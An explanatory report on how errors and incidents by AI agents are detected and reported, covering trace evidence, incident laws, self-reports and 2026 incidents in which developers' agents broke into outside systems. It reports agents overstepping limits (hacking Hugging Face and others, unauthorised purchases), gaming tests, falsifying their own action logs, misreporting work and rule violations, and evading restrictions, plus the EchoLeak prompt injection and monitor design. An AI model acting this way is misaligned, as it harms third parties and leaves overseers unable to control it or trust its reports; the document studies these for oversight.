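A correction is probably better evidence of an error if it comes after the agent has treated its work as finished, for example by telling the user that the task is done. A reverted commit is therefore closer to a cancelled drug order, although developers also revert sound changes when their plans change. Users also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as cost or a better idea.

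*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that searching traces for an agent's admission of a mistake would miss many failures. In 17 of the study's 95 failed runs, the agent that made the error, or the agent coordinating the work, flagged that something was wrong. In another 14, an agent only expressed doubt. A search that caught both would have found about a third of the failures. The number of false alarms it would raise is unclear because the study did not include successful runs.

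Agents tried to correct the error in 34 of the failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these attempts fully removed it. The agent typically changed its next action but still based it on the same false belief. This result partly reflects how the study chose its runs, since a run rescued by a correction would not have counted as a failure.

A search for corrections misses errors that were never corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the name back, so such a search would have found nothing, but a loop detector might have flagged the waiting.

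The same is true of the deleted measurements, at least at first. The agent did not restore the file, and the developer had no reason to interrupt. Months later, the colleague might find an old copy on a laptop and add it back to the repository. A search could link the new file to the earlier deletion, but only if it covered a much longer period than the 10 minutes hospitals use.

Before relying on signs of correction, an operator would need to know how many of them mark real errors. Adelman's team found this out by telephoning clinicians. There is no obvious way to do the same for an agent's own corrections. A model questioned afterwards usually has only the trace to work from, and agents' accounts of their work are often unreliable.

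For reverted commits and interruptions, researchers could ask the developer or user about them within a few hours. When an agent undid its own edit, they could restore the state just before it did so and let the agent finish the task with the edit in place. If, over several repeats, the result was usually worse than with the edit undone, the agent had probably corrected a real error. Ji and colleagues also branched from a saved state to test their interventions.

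These checks would measure the predictive value of the signs but not their sensitivity.

### Evidence in the trace, and facts missing from it

All four approaches depend on what the trace contains. Wang and colleagues caution that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for a judgment. How often this happens depends on the kind of task.

In the failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the evidence was usually present, but agents rarely acted on it. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, mostly answering questions that required searching the web. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified. The error typically began less than a fifth of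 the way through the run, so an attentive reader would often have had time to catch it.

These figures are provisional because a language model, Claude, produced the labels by reading each run and filling in a form. The researchers have no measure of how often a person would agree with those labels. In 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked, although the two labels had somewhat different definitions.

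Claude also read only failed runs. Contradictory evidence is easier to recognise when the reader knows that something went wrong, and successful runs may also contain a lot of it. The study therefore does not show that a judge reading new traces could tell failed runs from successful ones.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, created the opposite situation by giving five models 120 office tasks. In half of them, doing what the user asked would break company policy, but the agent couldn't see the facts that made the action forbidden. In one task, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" that only managers and the personnel department may see, but the sheet's name and location don't indicate this.

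Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks. The instructions to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions probably raised these numbers. Wu and Gong had people label all 600 traces, then ran two automatic checks. The first used only visible content, such as sums of money or the word "salary". The second, called Sentinel, also used the company's records of who could see each document and which contacts were still active. It applied each proposed action to a copy of those records and tested whether the result broke any of seven rules. The totals in the table are sums of the results for each model.

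| Check | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content only | 122 | 182 | 5 | 40% | 96% |
| With the company's records | 267 | 37 | 5 | 88% | 98% |

The content check was almost always right when it raised an alert, but it missed 60% of the violations. An operator who looked only at its alerts would have thought it excellent. Wu and Gong intended the check as a simple reference point, not as a match for commercial products. A model judge might find more violations by treating anything that looked sensitive as suspicious, but it could only guess when the records were all that distinguished a restricted sheet from a harmless one.

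Sentinel's result is close to a best case, because Wu and Gong wrote the tasks, records and rules themselves. Real records are often incomplete or out of date, and better rules cannot make up for missing facts. In a separate simulation, Sentinel detected every violation when the records were complete. When a random 10% of the people and documents were missing, it detected 87% of violations, and when half were missing, it detected 52%.

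Some of the tasks involved deleting or forwarding something whose importance was clear only from the records, such as emails about an ongoing legal case. Sentinel asked the user to confirm such deletions. Wu and Gong counted this as a miss because the request did not stop the action by itself. This type of task was among those that Sentinel missed most.

Asking for confirmation works only if the person asked knows what could be lost. The developer who wanted a tidy repository would probably have approved the deletion, because he didn't know about the measurements either. A list of backups might have shown that no other copy existed, but there may be no record that the colleague opened the file every three months. She would discover the loss when she next looked for the file, and the operator would learn of it only if she told someone.

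## Reporting systems for AI incidents, and agents that report on themselves

The colleague who lost her measurements might complain to the developer who ran the agent, and he might send feedback to the company that makes the agent. Either of them could submit the story to a public database of AI incidents. Nobody would have to tell a government, because the new reporting laws concern much more serious events.

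### Where people can report an incident

The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, the AI Vulnerability Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles. An incident that matters to only one office, such as a lost file, is unlikely to appear in either.

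Developers contribute little to these databases. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The entries can also be vague about causes. One classifies a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities as "distributional bias", which doesn't show whether, for example, the developer gave poor instructions to the people who rated its answers.

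Reports sent directly to the developer can be more useful. For example, a user who sends feedback to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets staff look up the log. But Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred. Outsiders also can't check what a developer concludes from the reports it receives.

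### What the law requires

By Wei and Heim's count, only China, the European Union, South Korea and California had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains. Members of the public can report incidents too. Summaries by two other firms, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier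 Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), together give four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
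- A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth kind can be a near-miss. If an agent deleted a customer's data, or nearly did, the event would not normally qualify as any of these kinds.

New York's RAISE Act also covers all frontier developers, who will report to the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*). They will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which predates the final amendments that brought the law closer to California's. New York's law will also exclude most near-misses if the state interprets "critical safety incident" as California does.

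The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, although Wei and Heim noted in November 2025 that this duty had not yet taken effect. The duty covers harm that has already occurred, not near-misses. A provider may send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

The two American laws require very little information. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The EU may require more. A 2025 draft of its code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events that led to the incident and a root-cause analysis.

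In both states, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or determines that it occurred. A developer will therefore have fewer incidents to report if it never searches its logs, and building a good detector adds to its legal duties. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but a fine for failing to report gives a company little reason to look for incidents.

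### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices in the design of a reporting system:

1. Whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable.
2. Who sends the reports and who receives them.
3. Whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights.
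4. How far a danger must develop before it is reportable, from a flaw in the system to a near-miss to actual harm.
5. Whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory.
6. Who can learn the reporter's identity.
7. What the recipient does with the report.

People are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so a government that wants both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable may need two reporting systems. In the nine industries, compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm. Compulsory reports can provide most of the information a regulator has. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

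For near-misses, Wei and Heim favour reporting channels that are open to employees, users and outside experts and are usually voluntary. They cite a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-miss. Their main argument is that near-misses are plentiful. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. These figures cover only the incidents staff chose to report, so they are a poor guide to how common near-misses are in hospitals, and a worse one for AI.

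The wording of a compulsory reporting duty can let companies avoid it. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" may similarly let AI developers decide that they don't have to report an event.

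Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would embrace a voluntary system like aviation's. When US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and already withhold technical details, and the industry has almost no unions to help run such a programme. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so it remains unclear from their study whether other measures, such as searching logs, would achieve more.

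### What the log adds to a report

Ezell and colleagues argue that public accounts of AI incidents leave out the evidence needed to explain them. They divide the possible causes into three types:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
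- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. Public advisories described the attack but not why it worked.

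All three types of cause may have contributed. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving, and the attacker could put text in an inbox that Copilot read. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or it may have distinguished the two and complied anyway. These two possibilities could need different fixes, and investigators would need the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning to tell them apart. Even those records might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

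In this case, the investigation began with the report, and the log could have shown the cause. A program searching for known attacks might well have missed a new one. But once the researchers had described the attack, Microsoft could have searched older logs for similar emails to see whether anyone had already used it. The hospital team at Duke did much the same when it used voluntary reports to write new detection rules.

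Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers put some evidence in every incident report and keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A log with personal information removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System | The exact version, harmless settings and links to public documents | Training methods, test results and a record of changes between versions |
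| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent tried to do, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Developers may delete the log before anyone asks for it. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing. The colleague in the tidying example opens her file every three months, so a log kept for 30 days could be gone before she noticed the loss. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, but tidying a repository might not seem risky.

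Their framework is a proposal, and they did not test whether investigators with these records would identify causes more accurately.

### Checking an agent's report against its log

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did. This is a new form of voluntary report, because the agent took part in the work and can include or omit mistakes. Agents write these summaries after almost every run, whereas nurses file reports only occasionally, and the operator can check each summary against the log.

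Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents gave developers during real work with the agents' logs. In 162 of them (37%), the log contradicted or did not support at least one claim. The researchers also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them, and 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent claimed to have fixed a database that was missing its tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every command that was supposed to create a table.

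*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found a much lower rate of a narrower problem, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes the work look finished and reports the job as done. It tested 14 combinations of models and software on small coding tasks that each offered such a shortcut. Most combinations never did both in any of their 12 runs, and the Codex and Gemini command-line agents did so twice. The 37% figure includes any unsupported claim, often in a long piece of work, so both results can be right.

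A mismatch between the report and the log can itself be a trigger. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses a language model to identify each claim in a report and look for evidence in the log. On 419 reports, its F1 score averaged 93% across the faithful and unfaithful classes. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

This search compares the agent's logged actions with its own claims, so it needs no written procedure for the work. It is therefore promising for open-ended tasks, but it can't detect harm that the agent describes accurately. If the agent in the tidying example said it had deleted 14 files that no program used, its statement would match the log.

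### Whether agents disclose broken rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit to breaking a rule. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without breaking one. In one task, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The rule was either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. In the runs described here, the software also told the agent to keep going until the task was done.

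A model judge classified the final reports after 178 violations. The table adds up the results for all 12 models.

| Final report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the violation, with or without a justification | 67 | 38% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Falsely claimed to have followed the rule | 60 | 34% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

In one serious false claim, an agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, then described the update as a draft awaiting approval. But about two thirds of the reports at least described the action, so a reader who knew the rule could have recognised the violation.

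In 87 of the 98 judged cases where the rule was in a document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the missing disclosures. The sample includes only tasks on which the model broke the rule when the software pressed it to finish and obeyed the rule otherwise. Disclosure may be more or less common after other violations.

The six models that broke rules most often disclosed 24 of their 119 judged violations (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). Suppose one model breaks a rule in 60 of 100 runs and discloses 20% of the violations, and another breaks it in 16 of 100 and discloses 75%. Each produces 12 disclosures, although the first model broke the rule almost four times as often. Self-reports are therefore as unreliable for ranking models as nurses' reports are for ranking wards.

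### Training models to admit what they did

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make a model more honest when questioned. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted the error when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, the model gave a right answer and confirmed it when asked.

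The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. The researchers also ran each of the four tasks without a secret goal so they could count false confessions.

When asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted it, with an average F1 score of 0.98, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, because open questions led to more denials.

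If hidden goals were rare, most confessions could be false even with a false-confession rate of 1%, just as most alerts were false in the example of the 100,000 runs.

Caution is also warranted because the model disclosed the goal only when asked, and the training did not make it less likely to pursue the goal. The model also confessed to what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Those instructions were in the system prompt, so an operator with the full trace could have read them there. Confessions would be more useful for a goal that a model had picked up in training, which would not appear in any prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

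### Which human barriers remain

Some of the reasons people don't report incidents don't apply to agents. An agent can write a report in seconds at the end of a long task, and it has no colleague waiting or shift to finish. An operator can question it after every run, whereas the nurses and pharmacists in Jha and colleagues' hospital study needed repeated prompting. Somebody still has to read the reports, and a large operator could receive far more of them than any hospital.

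Like hospital staff, agents often fail to recognise their own errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software that they built in stages. After a failed stage, they failed to notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. When an agent's own final test passed, the work passed the hidden tests for that stage only 52.7% of the time. An agent could therefore truthfully report that its tests had passed even though its work was faulty.

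People may also hide mistakes to protect their careers. The closest equivalent for a model is training that rewards success and gives no credit for admitting failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this by having a small model solve arithmetic puzzles, combining four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to say when it had failed. Then they trained it further 20 separate times, with a reward based only on the puzzle's outcome.

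The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49%. But the share of failures they disclosed ranged from 26% to 90%, and they falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 68% before this training to 63% after it, and half of the models disclosed more than before. Rewarding success made disclosure unpredictable but didn't consistently reduce it. In another test, changing only how the computer rounded its calculations produced disclosure rates from 19% to 85%.

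If larger agents behave the same way, an operator could install a new version with the same benchmark score and see it admit far fewer failures, even though it failed just as often. The evidence for larger models is weaker, because their success at the puzzles also varied more between training runs. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed answers, but this made the smallest models worse at the puzzles.

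Like hospital staff, agents can also see a reportable event as part of normal work. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule, citing it in 83% of the judged violations. An agent that treats finishing the task as permission to override a rule may describe its actions accurately but not think it has anything to confess.

### Obstacles to sharing what logs reveal

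A developer that finds an incident in its logs may be unable or unwilling to share the evidence. Logs can contain users' private messages, and confidentiality agreements may prevent the developer from keeping or sharing them. Logs may also reveal trade secrets, such as the design of the scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system through which organisations could exchange this evidence.

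Companies also worry about liability. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear a court will see them. This would harm log-based detection more than reporting, because a person can still describe an unlogged event but a detector could not find it. A detector could also find thousands of near-misses in a month, and the company's lawyers might see each one as evidence against it.

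Several protections could make sharing easier:

- **Limited access.** Investigators could study the complete log and the model at the developer's offices, while other readers saw only a version without private details.
- **Confidential reports.** California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised annual summaries (McGuireWoods (2025)).
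- **Limits on use in court.** In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had legal protection of this kind.
- **A recipient that cannot punish.** NASA runs aviation's confidential scheme partly because it does not regulate airlines.

Confidentiality also makes reports harder to check, as it did in air traffic control. An outside researcher with only an annual summary could not compare a developer's report with its log, or recognise that two companies had reported the same flaw. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the incident data or sending regular reports on trends to an oversight body.

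Protecting only the report would leave a developer open to a lawsuit based on the trace, like the nurse whose error also appears in the audit log. Extending the protection to every log would remove that risk but could also prevent people harmed by an agent from proving what happened. A narrower rule could protect the developer's report and analysis while leaving the original log available to anyone with a legal claim.

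## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered or interfered with outside computer systems without permission. Developers can disclose only the incidents they know about, and the published dates show how long some of these went unnoticed. Most happened while the developers were training or testing models, often with some safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how customers' agents behave. They are more useful as case reports on detection, because the agents took real actions that the affected organisations could also have noticed.

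### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test they were taking of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

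OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on July 19, and responders traced it to agents taking the same test. The responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

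Both companies had detailed logs. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and OpenAI's report has a timeline of the agents' actions, to the minute, starting on April 20. But the companies had to compare their findings to learn that they were investigating the same incident, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it and OpenAI didn't know whom its misbehaving agents had attacked.

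The discovery also depended partly on luck. The July 19 alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no such alert, although Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI.

OpenAI noticed related behaviour three times before the break-in and once after it:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
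|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | A server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed security tests on July 7 |
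| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to research accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

People noticed the behaviour a month before any of these alerts and more than six weeks before the break-in. Staff had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance. As at Reagan National Airport, the organisation had the warning but did not act on it in time. OpenAI is now setting up a procedure for escalating concerns from employees and automatic monitors.

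The number of earlier failures is in dispute. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had missed warnings. No court had ruled on the allegation by then.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let outsiders read some of its logs. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

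The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions, though the changes were all small. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors, so the two accounts may refer to different copies of the record. A detector is safer if it searches a log that the agent cannot alter. The agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI found that they were very open about this in their written reasoning,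 so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence.

### Anthropic's search of its own logs

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three separate incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but there was in fact access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using.

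Anthropic identified all three incidents by the second day of the review, although the earliest dated from April. The evidence was in the transcripts, which included the models' reasoning. In four of the six runs, the model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

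Before July, Anthropic generally had software review only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. If a random share $q$ of all runs is reviewed, the chance that the sample includes at least one of $n$ bad runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% chance of including an incident that occurred in only one run.

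Searching every run can produce far more false alarms than real incidents, because incidents are rare. They appeared in six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A program that found all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise 141 false alarms, about 24 for every real incident (a positive predictive value of about 4%). Reviewers could work through 147 flags in a one-off search, but a permanent monitor with the same performance would keep producing false alarms at that ratio. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts its search flagged or how it checked for incidents the search had missed.

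None of the three affected organisations had reported a problem. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security software detected and removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review.

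The search also shows how a report and a log can complement each other. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look and a description of what to look for, much as, in Macrae's example, airlines check every aircraft of a type after one is found to have a faulty wire. Anthropic could then use its logs to find out within two days whether something similar had happened in its own tests.

However, the review covered only security tests. On July 18, five days before the review began, a smaller Anthropic model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip went into spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the event on October 9, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

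### Other incidents and how long they took to find

Meta's incident came to light through a report by The Information, which Meta confirmed in August, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. One of Meta's models had breached another company during a security test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, the same contractor involved in Anthropic's incidents. Google also traced an incident to a misconfigured test.

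YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the Australian government began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. The agent reportedly accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI reportedly knew by August and told the government on September 10.

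Outside evaluators found other cases. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). In its own review, published on October 23, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malware.

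Transluce, a research lab, reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. It thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently say whose agents they were. Hugging Face had the same problem, since an outsider may recognise an agent's activity but need the developer's logs to tell whose agent it is.

OpenAI has found many more incidents by reviewing old records. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected, Tom's Guide reports. Its public incident page later listed 19 cases, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune. Most of the 19 happened in May or June but came to light months later. In one, on June 26, an agent made a purchase using a cryptocurrency wallet that was not part of its task,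 and OpenAI did not identify the purchase until September.

OpenAI noticed one later incident much more quickly. On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported later that month that OpenAI had stopped the run.

The table shows the number of days from each event until the developer discovered it or learned that its agents were responsible, and the number of days until someone made it public. Ranges appear where the sources give only the month or disagree slightly.

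| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Days until the developer knew | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | 9 | 5 (Hugging Face), 10 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent accesses Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Not stated | 44–74 | Not stated (government told after 84) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic's review | 85–114 for the earliest | 91–120 for the earliest |
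| Meta model breaches another company | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google model accesses real systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI agent contacts outside chatbot | September 20 | Not stated | Not stated | 5–7 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act without permission in a UK test | Not stated | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to police | July 18 | Not stated | Not stated | 83 |
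| OpenAI agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | OpenAI, method not stated | 67–96 | More than 100 |
| Agents try to hack Canadian archives | May 28 | Transluce | Developer not confirmed | 123 |

No source reports that an automatic monitor at the developer was the first to detect any of these ten events. OpenAI acted quickly on the September 20 event, so a monitor may have detected it, but the reports do not say how it was detected.

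### What developers monitor

Before July, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored some of their agents' work closely and other parts much less. OpenAI had software that read agents' written reasoning, but mainly for employees' internal coding work. The software mostly didn't cover agents in training and testing, so for those OpenAI relied on security tools that watched for unusual network and account activity. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap, especially for tests run with contractors.

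| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What monitors read now | Reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions in training, tests and internal coding. The aim is to cover all work in which a model has tools | Security tests and high-risk training in real time. Most other internal agent work afterwards |
| What happens after a flag | Staff should get a notice within 30 minutes, and the most serious flags page someone at any hour | In tests, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
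| Number of alerts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Predictive value and sensitivity | Not stated | Not stated |

Under OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, the paged teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders understood much of what the agents were doing but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false to keep it running.

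OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what had happened, and it does not say how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. If there were too many, staff might have dismissed the real alert.

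Another kind of monitor reads a whole run instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes got around a restriction through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use and added a monitor that follows the run as it develops. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the run and ask the user to review it. The user may then let the run continue.

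OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It gave no rates, and the model did not always misbehave the same way in the replays.

One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. A hospital would call this a near-miss, because only luck prevented the harm. Grading misses by their outcome may make a developer's monitor look safer than it is.

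Like the developer who wanted a tidy repository, the user who reviews a pause may also not know whom else the action could affect.

People reviewing flags can also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to find faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. By April, problems had begun to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. During a month-long freeze that month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some true flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. It does not say how often this happened.

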